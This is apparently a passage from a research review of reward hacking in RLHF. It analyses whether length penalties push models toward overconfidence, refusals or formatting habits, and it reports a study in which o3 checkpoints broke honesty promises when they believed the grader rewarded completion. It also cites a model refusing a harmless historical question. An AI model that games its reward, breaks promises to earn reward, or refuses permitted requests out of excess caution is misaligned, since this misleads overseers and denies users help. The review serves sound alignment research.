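with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. The team trained four runs with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each, and capped answers at 256 tokens during training.

They then tested all twelve trained models and the starting model. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with open answers, each model gave an answer and estimated the probability that it was right, and another language model graded the answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, each model only had to pick a letter. To measure sycophancy, they counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objected.

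The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
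| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Right answer gets higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
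| Abandons a correct answer | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than without the penalty. The models stated slightly more confidence, got far fewer TriviaQA questions right, and were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change detectably. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from ordinary RLHF. Leng and colleagues had seen overconfidence after ordinary PPO training, but these runs were short and may have stopped before that effect appeared.

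Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence, and they class the result as harmful bias substitution.

### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

The experiment establishes that the penalty did harm, but it is much less clear that the harm came from a new exploit. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so about four-fifths of the extra overconfidence comes from models answering less accurately with nearly the same confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 0.03 either way, but the actual interval is 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs differed a lot.

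A simpler explanation is that brevity itself caused the damage. A model that drops caveats to save tokens may also state higher probabilities. The penalty also discourages working through a question before answering, which could make a small model answer some questions wrong. MMLU would not reveal this, because its one-letter answers cannot be shortened. This explanation is weakened by the format of the TriviaQA test, which requires one guess and a probability in a single reply and so leaves little room for reasoning even without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues do not report how long those replies were, which leaves the question open.

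They also did not measure how often the models declined to answer. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence figures could not produce the drop in accuracy. That is true, but it doesn't rule out more refusals, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer whatever confidence goes with it.

There may also have been little length bias to remove. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token cap limited their growth. In the math test of Fein and colleagues, this reward model scored correct solutions lower when they were verbose. In a separate experiment, Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and found that the model's scores had a correlation with length of only 0.13 on general instructions and 0.02 on math.

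Setting λ = 4 was enough to bring answers back to about their original length. The changes in confidence and accuracy there were small and at or near the limit of statistical significance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than the starting model's. A penalty that strong rewards brevity, and "overcorrection" describes its effect at least as well as "substitution" does. Under the outcome table of Lamparth and colleagues, the choice between those labels depends entirely on whether a 0.04 rise in stated confidence counts as an exploit.

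The idea that a length penalty frees pressure for other exploits also fits GRPO poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 3 and do not depend on length, and that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. At λ = 8, the penalty has a standard deviation of 4, which raises the total to 5. Standard GRPO divides by that total, so every other rewarded feature, including confidence, has 60% of its previous influence on the update. In this case, the penalty reduces the pressure for other exploits, and confidence can rise only because it is linked to length.

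Several small experiments could separate the explanations. Someone could train the model on the length penalty alone, with no reward model. If confidence rose just as much, the rise could be explained without assuming that the reward model scores confident answers higher. Prompting the starting model to answer briefly, with no further training, would show how much of the change comes from brevity alone. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a third check, measuring whether the reward model gives higher scores to these policies' more confident answers when length is held equal.

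### Refusals that survive a length penalty

Excessive caution is another candidate besides confidence. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained three language models with PPO and tracked how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the starting models. Under ordinary PPO, the win rate fell sharply late in training. Adding Singhal and colleagues' length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Something other than length was contributing to the decline, and the team points to excessive caution.

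One example is a question about why serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The model trained with a length penalty refused to discuss it and offered to help with another topic. The model trained without the penalty also refused, but at much greater length, urging the user to seek professional help and disconnect from the internet. The penalty removed the padding but not the refusal, so caution remained an exploit after the length control.

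This is unsurprising because the reward model learned from Anthropic's HH comparisons, in which a refusal is often the most harmless reply. A length penalty could make refusals more common, since declining takes fewer words than a good answer. But Miao and colleagues show refusals only in examples and do not count them under either policy, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the model more or less cautious.

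Their own remedy penalizes any change from the starting model in the energy loss of the network's last layer, rather than targeting a named feature. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values going into the layer minus the sum of those coming out. They penalize it because it grew during PPO and was unusually large for answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama model to the length-penalized one in 69% of comparisons and the reverse in 9%. Against a policy trained with ODIN, the figures were 61% and 11%. These margins suggest that length controls leave a good deal of reward hacking in place, though the comparisons do not identify which features it uses.

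Penalties on the length of a model's reasoning seem to have milder side effects, at least in small models that solve math problems. In early 2026, two researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using a reward that gave credit only for correct solutions, and less credit for longer ones. Accuracy on competition problems held up. When a hint in a question changed the models' answers, they stated their reliance on it in their written reasoning more often than before. But the smaller model took more shortcuts, and its accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%. Refusals of requests involving fraud also became terser, though the overall refusal rate barely moved. No learned reward model was involved, so these runs could not show whether models would switch to exploiting confidence or lists. The results do suggest that a length penalty is safer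 when only correct answers are rewarded for brevity.

### Calibrated rewards under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N to test the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the average reward at each length. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer, with and without calibration. They also tested the correction of Fein and colleagues, which removes one direction from the reward model's internal representation.

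As intended, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and its sign reversed in three reward models.

The first three numeric columns give the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The last two show how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the corrected reward over the one chosen with the original reward, after adjusting for length.

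| Reward model | Original | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

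An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Answers to a story request average 400 words and score about 2, while answers to a factual question average 50 words and score about 0. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the score. Across the two prompts, though, reward rises by 2 points over 350 words, and calibration subtracts that slope. A 450-word story then scores about 0.6 less than an equally good 350-word one, so the correction favors shorter stories even though the original reward model scored both lengths equally.

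On the GSM8K math problems, the error went the other way. After calibration, all five reward models favoured longer solutions to the same problem. This would make sense if harder problems draw solutions that are both longer and more often wrong, because calibration would then correct for their lower rewards as if they came from a bias against length. The accuracy of the solutions AllenAI's model picked fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for each of the other four models changed by less than a point.

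Fein and colleagues' correction did better, probably because it compares long and short answers to the same prompt. It brought the correlation with length on AlpacaEval closer to zero in all five reward models and improved the win rate in four. The exception was again AllenAI's model. Its correlation with length almost disappeared, but its choices became worse, so the removed direction may have carried useful information.

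A reversed correlation does not reliably mean worse answers, since the smallest Skywork model had both the strongest reversal and the largest gain in win rate from calibration. All the win rates after calibration are within two points of an even split. Lamparth and colleagues also used a single calibration strength for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues allow developers to adjust it. The experiment does show that a correction can pass its own test while the preference for length persists or reverses in the comparisons that matter. It does not show that the preference moved to another feature, because the team did not measure confidence, formatting or flattery in the answers that the reward models picked.

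### Thirty published corrections

Most developers of bias corrections have not made those measurements either. Lamparth and colleagues sorted the 30 works they surveyed by what the reported results could show about the trained or selected answers.

| Evidence about quality after optimization | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

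Of the five works where quality fell, two take their evidence from the best-of-N experiment above, and a third is Park and colleagues' work on length-penalized DPO. On Reddit summaries at β = 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues describe the change as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had one training run, so neither calculation accounts for chance differences between runs.

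Only three of the 12 works that reported an improvement tracked any other feature of the answers. All three tracked length, which was often already a target of the correction. One also counted refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with its correction. None of the 30 works measured how much confidence the answers expressed.

In most of these works, answers improved on the chosen test, which is still good news for users. But this literature contains almost no evidence for or against exploits changing form, because that was rarely measured. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show whether such changes are common or rare.

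### Errors that a group of reward models share

An older remedy is meant to avoid the need to choose features. In 2023, several teams proposed scoring each answer with an ensemble of reward models, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries and assistant replies in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models.

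On ordinary preference data, the reward models for any one task were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed much more once a system started to optimize against them. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of the same 16 more than half the time. Combining five reward models, for example by taking their median score, reduced reward hacking, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best.

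Other exploits persisted because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Summaries became too long when the reward measured quality and too short when it measured factual consistency. The assistant also overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, the whole ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not respond to the user.

The way errors average explains both results. Each member's score can be written as the true reward plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, averaging five scores reduces their standard deviation to about 45% of its original size but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general proof that a large ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

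When a developer adds an ensemble, some exploits may fade while users start to complain about formulaic answers. This could look like migration, even though the ensemble's members had rewarded those formats all along. Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare how common the formats were under an ensemble and under a single reward model, so we can't tell from their results whether the ensemble made them more common.

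### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a more recent method that looks for exploits during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested it on two tasks, replying to patients in counseling conversations and writing short stories. Because Dynalize keeps optimizing after each correction, it comes closer than any other published experiment to reproducing the situation in which a developer closes one loophole after another.

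The method works in a loop:

1. The policy writes 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at every training step, and the reward model scores them.
2. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of these replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, and writes a short description of any it finds.
3. The system adds at most one new description to a list of active penalties. It drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.
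4. A smaller language model checks every reply against the whole list, and each match costs half a point:

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the reply triggers).

The reward model for counseling learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the one for fiction learned from readers' preferences between stories. Baldo and colleagues measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counseling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for fiction (scored from 0 to 100). The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

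| | Reward model only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, late score | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counseling, late reward | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, best score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Fiction, late score | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Fiction, late reward | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Dynalize reached a slightly lower reward but avoided most of the decline in benchmark scores. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found a similar or larger advantage in counseling. There was only one run of each kind, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

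The unpenalized policies had become repetitive. By the end of training, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the prompt. On MindEval, the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the policy's best point to 2.52.

### The order of the penalties

The system found 20 bad habits in counseling and 15 in fiction. The table lists some of them with the training step at which each penalty first took effect or returned.

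| Step | Counseling | Step | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Credits the patient with an insight they have not voiced | 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but makes no sense |
| 25 | Explains the science behind a simple exercise | 25 | Excessive length |
| 37 | Asks several questions at once | 30 | Excessive length with a repeating plot |
| 47 | Opens with filler such as "Okay, so" | 45 | Excessive length, again |
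| 87 | Puts a disclaimer before an observation | 50 | Long sentimental epilogue |
| 97 | Offers a menu of options | 95 | Opponent who changes sides after one short speech |
| 102 | Gives a small lecture nobody asked for | 135 | Twist that reveals a hidden act of heroism |
| 152 | Inserts asides between dashes | 180 | Revelations that keep adding length |

In counseling, hedged disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark" appeared at step 87, after penalties on several kinds of elaboration. This looks a lot like an optimizer moving from one exploit to the next. A reward model trained on psychologists' choices might well favour such a tentative tone, unlike most reward models.

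The order of the penalties is poor evidence that the policy's habits changed, however, because the instructions guarantee that the penalties will differ. The prompt for the model that writes the penalties includes all the active ones and tells it to skip them. A second check rejects any candidate that resembles an existing penalty, including doubtful cases. Even if the policy's habits never changed, the system would name the most obvious one first and the others at later steps. Hedged disclaimers may have been present from early on and only named later.

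Some of the listed penalties also overlap, despite the filter. Five of the 20 counseling penalties, at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient did not ask for. In fiction, the epilogues and chains of revelations make a story longer, so the later penalties partly describe the same padding in a different form.

Baldo and colleagues found evidence against substitution when they tested replies from the counseling policy trained on the reward model alone for all 20 habits. More than 90% of the replies showed at least one habit, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. The average almost tripled during training, so the habits spread even without penalties.

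This end-of-training comparison cannot by itself rule out a temporary shift. Hedging could have risen because of the earlier penalties and then fallen once it was penalized too. Comparing how often both policies hedged just before step 87 would test this. The team did track replies that begin with "Okay" throughout training. These spread in the same way with and without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered them. Penalties on other habits neither caused this one nor held it back, as one would expect if each habit was rewarded separately.

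### A reward model retrained on its own exploits

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies from the counseling run, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored well with the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training set and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test comparisons was 78.6%, nearly the same as the original model's 78.5%.

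A policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too. MindEval scores rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. This is good evidence that correcting a list of known faults does not make a reward model safe to optimize against for long, even when the list comes from the same policy and the same task.

When the team ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. A comparison of the two lists supports a weaker claim about new exploits, because six of the 15 clearly penalize a habit from the original list.

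| Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|
| Stacked multi-part questions | Stacked multi-part questions; expanding a single question into a chain |
| Excessive reflective restatement before question | Excessive restatement before question; reflective restatement before question |
| Either/or option menu framing | Stacking multiple choice options in questions |
| Unwarranted psychoeducation inflation | Over-explaining clinical rationale |

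Four more, including overly detailed instructions, overlap in part. About five have no clear counterpart, such as praising the patient's remarks as "useful" and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. One penalty came back under exactly the same title, so the new run evidently started with an empty list. The differences between the lists therefore can't be due to the instruction to report only new habits. The repeats suggest that retraining failed to remove some of the preferences it targeted.

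The list of penalties also changes when the reward model stays the same. In another experiment, the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and the original reward model scored each reply. Dynalize wrote 13 penalties in that run. By the same kind of comparison, about six clearly repeat the original list and about four are new, so changing the training setup altered the list roughly as much as retraining the reward model did. These counts depend on how strictly one matches the descriptions, but they give little reason to attribute the new habits to the retraining.

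Soon after adding a penalty for over-explaining, the system added another for a new habit, replies so short that they seemed dismissive, such as "Night." Nothing like it appears on the original list. The 15,000 pairs may have caused it, since many of them taught the reward model to prefer a plain reply to an elaborate one, and a model that learns this too broadly will reward saying almost nothing. The penalty for over-explaining was already active and could have had the same effect. In either case, a control would have created an exploit, although the exploit still involves length, with replies that are too short instead of too long.

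To confirm this, Baldo and colleagues would need to count the very short replies from policies trained on the original and retrained reward models, with no penalties in either run. They also have the data to check both policies for every habit on both lists. This would show which habits became more common after retraining and which were present from the start.

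## Whether the optimizer takes the next cheapest feature

The strong form of the claim predicts that after a length control, the policy will shift to whichever other feature now raises reward most easily. The GRPO runs of Lamparth and colleagues did not establish that the reward model's preferences determined which property of the answers changed, and several more ordinary explanations also fit the observations.

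### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | A finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy moves to the next cheapest feature | The control makes the feature more common, and the cheapest feature rises most | The length penalty raised stated confidence by 0.04, but nobody had ranked the candidates beforehand |
| The feature was there earlier and people noticed it later | Matched runs with and without the control show it equally often | Openings with "Okay" spread alike in Baldo and colleagues' two counseling runs until a penalty covered them |
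| Shortening changes the answers directly | Any way of shortening has the same effect, even a request for brevity | Lost accuracy accounts for about four-fifths of the extra overconfidence in the GRPO runs |
| The control overcorrected | Quality falls, and a weaker control does less harm | Clear harm appeared only at the penalty that made answers shorter than the starting model's |
| Developers selected for the feature | It spreads from one release to the next, but not within a training run | Meta promoted a chat variant that it had optimized for human preference |
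| The model inherited the feature from other models' text | It is common before preference training starts | Zhang and colleagues' starting model used lists in 27% of answers but bold in only 0.4% |

Several of these can be true at once. A model might inherit its use of lists, learn to use bold text from a reward model, and drop caveats because of a length penalty, while a user would see only a general change in style.

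Inheritance from another model is the hardest explanation to rule out because it can happen in two ways. A model can pick up another model's habits from the text used in supervised training, before preference training begins, or from a reward model that learned to favour such text. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers that sounded like one particular Qwen model, so a policy could drift towards that style without training on that model's output. Neither route requires a length control, so inheritance would produce the same drift in a matched run without one.

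Matched runs can therefore separate causes that depend on the control from those that do not. They can't distinguish the next exploit from a side effect of shortening, because the control causes both. To separate those two, the developer has to repeat the comparison with a second reward model that ignores the suspected feature. In the earlier linear example, where length has a weight of 3 and quality a weight of 1, the second feature increases by these amounts when a control removes the reward for length.

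| Training condition | Reward favours the feature (weight 1) | Reward ignores it (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same β, correlation with length −0.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Same KL, no correlation | 1.35 | 0 |
| Same KL, correlation with length −0.4 | 2.27 | 1.20 |

The difference between the two columns is the part of the rise that depends on the reward model rewarding the feature. It is zero in the first row, where the control only removes a side effect of the length reward, and a little under half of the rise in the last row.

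The reward models needed for such a test already exist for formatting. Zhang and colleagues built one that chose bold text in about half of their edited pairs, and another that chose it far more often. The test would take four sets of training runs, using each reward model with and without a length penalty.

### What cheapness predicts

How easily the optimizer can raise reward through a feature depends on the feature's reward weight and how much it varies across the reference policy's answers. Researchers can measure both before adding a control, so they can test the claim by predicting which feature the optimizer will exploit next.

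The prediction that the optimizer moves to the next feature that is easiest to exploit fails in the linear model with β fixed. The drift formula from Lamparth and colleagues omits the feature's own reward weight, so how easy a feature is to exploit does not predict its drift.

If the KL is fixed and the remaining features are uncorrelated with length and with one another, removing the length reward multiplies the shift in each of them by the same factor. Measured in standard deviations, the feature that yields the most reward for a given KL then rises most, but it had also shifted furthest of these features before the control. The forecast is therefore that the next exploit will be the second-worst exploit of the uncontrolled run.

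Correlation with length complicates this. In this invented example, length has a weight of 2 and β starts at 1. The other features are uncorrelated with one another, all features have a standard deviation of 1, and the example omits quality.

| Feature | Reward weight | Correlation with length | Change at the same β | Change at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +1.08 |
| Lists | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
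| Confidence | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.60 | +1.01 |

Bold is the cheapest feature and confidence the most expensive. At a fixed β, only confidence rises. At a fixed KL, bold rises most and confidence rises almost as much, while lists fall slightly even though they are cheaper than confidence. A forecast based on reward weights alone would correctly identify the feature that rises most under only one of these training setups.

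The published results allow one rough check after the fact. The GRPO runs used Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model whose preferences Fein and colleagues had measured separately. It scored the plain version of a wrong answer above the hedged version about 95% of the time, but favored a user's wrong suggestion in only 31% of cases. On those figures, confidence was the easier exploit. Under the length penalty, stated confidence rose and the rate of giving in to a user's objection did not change detectably, as we would expect if the optimizer takes the easier exploit first.

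This is weak support. With two candidates, a guess is right half the time. We also can't infer much about the size of the reward gap from how often a reward model prefers one version, and a hedging phrase is different from a stated probability. Worse, we would expect the same result under the rival explanation, because shortening alone can remove hedges.

A proper test would need perhaps ten features. The developer would estimate each feature's reward weight from edited pairs, and its spread and correlation with length from many answers to the same prompts. They would use these estimates to forecast which features would rise most under the length control, then train matched runs with and without the control and compare the forecast ranking with the observed one. With ten features, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The forecast should also beat two simpler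 ones, based on correlation with length alone and on which features had already risen most, or the "next cheapest feature" hypothesis would add nothing to the explanation.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have reported the same problem for longer. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented classifiers that seemed to rely more on one shortcut after training had suppressed another. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not elsewhere. One of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background behind a car and an object beside it.

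Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that doesn't require the classifier to rely more on the second shortcut. In Alavi's model, the classifier adds up evidence from a core feature, such as the shape of the car, and from several shortcuts that are independent of one another once the label is known. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds of matching the label. When the developer suppresses a shortcut by editing the training images so that the shortcut varies at random, its weight falls to zero and the other weights don't change.

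Suppose the core feature matches the label in 90% of training images, the background in 95% and the object in 80%. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows the total evidence for the correct label when the core feature is intact, with a negative total meaning an error.

| Test image | No correction | Object suppressed | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 |
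| Unusual background only | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 |
| Unusual object only | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 |
| Both unusual | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 |

Suppressing the object makes the classifier fail on cars with an unusual background, which it used to get right. The weight on the background is 2.94 both before and after, so the classifier has not started relying more on the background. It fails because the usual object had helped offset the misleading background and no longer does. A group of images goes from right to wrong exactly when its original total log-odds is positive but no larger than the log-odds of the suppressed shortcut, as 0.64 is here.

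Alavi proves that correcting for more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group. Not every shortcut needs correcting, because the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. In this example, suppressing the background alone is therefore enough.

In simulations of 19,200 combinations of correction, shortcut and group, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted 99.4% of the time. When only half of the training inputs had been edited, the suppressed shortcut kept some weight, so the effect was smaller and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks trained on images with planted shortcuts also showed the predicted pattern.

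Alavi also analyzes a procedure that repeatedly finds the shortcut to which the current model reacts most, suppresses it and looks again. Under Alavi's assumptions, this procedure uncovers shortcuts in strictly decreasing order of strength, even though all of them were in use from the start. Simulations recovered that order in 94% to 98% of cases. A developer who always fixes the most conspicuous exploit would likewise find exploits in order from strong to weak, even if none ever became more common. The order in which developers report exploits therefore can't confirm the strong claim.

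The parallel with language models is limited because a classifier learns from a fixed set of images, whereas a policy in RLHF trains on answers it generates. A feature that becomes slightly more common in those answers therefore gets more chances to earn reward. This feedback helped bold text spread over Zhang and colleagues' three rounds of DPO, but Alavi's model has no such feedback.

Reviews of the field also don't settle how strongly shortcuts affect one another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, and that the usual tests only check whether a model avoids shortcuts someone has listed. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) leaves measuring how one shortcut influences another to future research.

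### Exploits that resist correction

Fein and colleagues classify reward model biases by how easily a developer can remove them. They call biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and the order of answers low-complexity, because deleting one or a few directions from the reward model's internal representation largely corrects them. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' styles are high-complexity. They suggest that these biases are entangled with signals of quality and with each other, so trying to correct one is likely to redirect the bias instead of removing it.

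That last suggestion is not independent support for bias substitution, because it cites the theory of Lamparth and colleagues, and Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers. The sorting is based on measurements of reward models, and the team trained no policy on the corrected rewards. They use the sorting only to describe which biases respond to a simple fix, and do not claim that those biases are literally linear inside the network.

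The division still helps explain the order in which exploits draw complaints, because an exploit that is easy for a policy to use can be hard for developers to remove. "You're right" is about as easy to produce as any text, yet sycophancy resisted the correction that worked on hedging. If developers keep removing whatever they can, the exploits that remain will be the ones that are hard to correct, regardless of how easy they are to use. Complaints would then shift from length to flattery over the years, even if no individual policy had switched from one to the other.

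Some evidence on what networks learn first supports part of the claim. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory in which reinforcement learning with deep networks moves from simple policies with high regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex ones with low regret. Training followed this pattern in a small grid-like environment, where regret dropped suddenly as the policy's complexity jumped. Length behaved like an early, simple strategy in Park and colleagues' DPO runs, where answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch.

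But in that theory, the criteria for reward stay the same throughout, and each stage earns more reward than the last. The theory predicts that simple strategies come before complex ones, but not what happens when a developer removes the reward for a strategy the policy has already learned. The policy might then move to a more complex and better strategy.

### Recurrence without a goal

Substitution could be common without the system intending to evade the controls. The classifiers have no plans about their training, yet their errors reappeared elsewhere after a correction.

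Best-of-N shows the same thing with language models, because it never changes the model. When the reward model favoured bold text and lists, the selected answers still contained more of both, so the increase didn't come from a goal that the language model had acquired.

A recurring exploit raises the learned reward, becomes more common as optimization continues, and should reverse if the preference behind it changes sign. There is no reason to expect any of this from a random fault, such as a bug or a batch of corrupted data. Baldo and colleagues' counseling policy showed the first two properties, since its habits almost tripled while its reward climbed. When a fault has these properties, repairing single outputs will not help for long, because the objective that produced those outputs remains.

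### Models that track their grader

The language of seeking applies more literally to a different kind of system. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model, an automated test or a monitor. The paper stresses that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing its grader.

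The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the team changes what the model believes by fine-tuning two copies on invented documents that describe opposite preferences. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set swaps these preferences. If each copy then does what it was taught the grader rewards, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The team avoids stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

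They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

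Under the first belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before the fine-tuning. The second belief made it honest and accounted for nearly all of the effect. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it believed would earn reward.

Some of the study's documents described style preferences in code, such as whether the grader or the users liked list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed little over the run. So a model can adopt a stylistic feature because it believes a grader prefers it, which is much closer to the popular picture of an optimizer looking for its next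 exploit.

The finding may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

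The same method could test padding. One copy of a chat model would train on documents saying that its grader prefers long answers, and another on documents saying that it prefers short ones. A model that pads from habit would write at about the same length in both cases, while a reward-seeker would adjust. The two should also react differently to a new length control. A habit fades gradually over many updates, and any other habit spreads only after it has been rewarded itself. A reward-seeker that learned of the change could alter its length, tone and formatting at once, including features that had never been rewarded. None of the results from the length and formatting experiments require reward-seeking to explain them, but most of those experiments used small models and a single reward model, conditions in which a simple habit is enough to score well.

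### Which training conditions favour reward-seeking

Training diversity may affect whether a model learns specific habits or learns to seek reward more generally. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, with enough diversity, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Intuitively, working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit of adding lists is useful only where the grader rewards lists.

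If that is right, repeated patching could train a model to work out what the current grader rewards. Each correction changes what the reward favours, so this strategy would stay useful as fixed habits lost their value. This is speculation, since the toy model doesn't cover length controls, and most corrections are small next to the differences between, say, a coding test and a chat reward. Still, it is a reason to include a test for reward-seeking when a developer patches the same model repeatedly.

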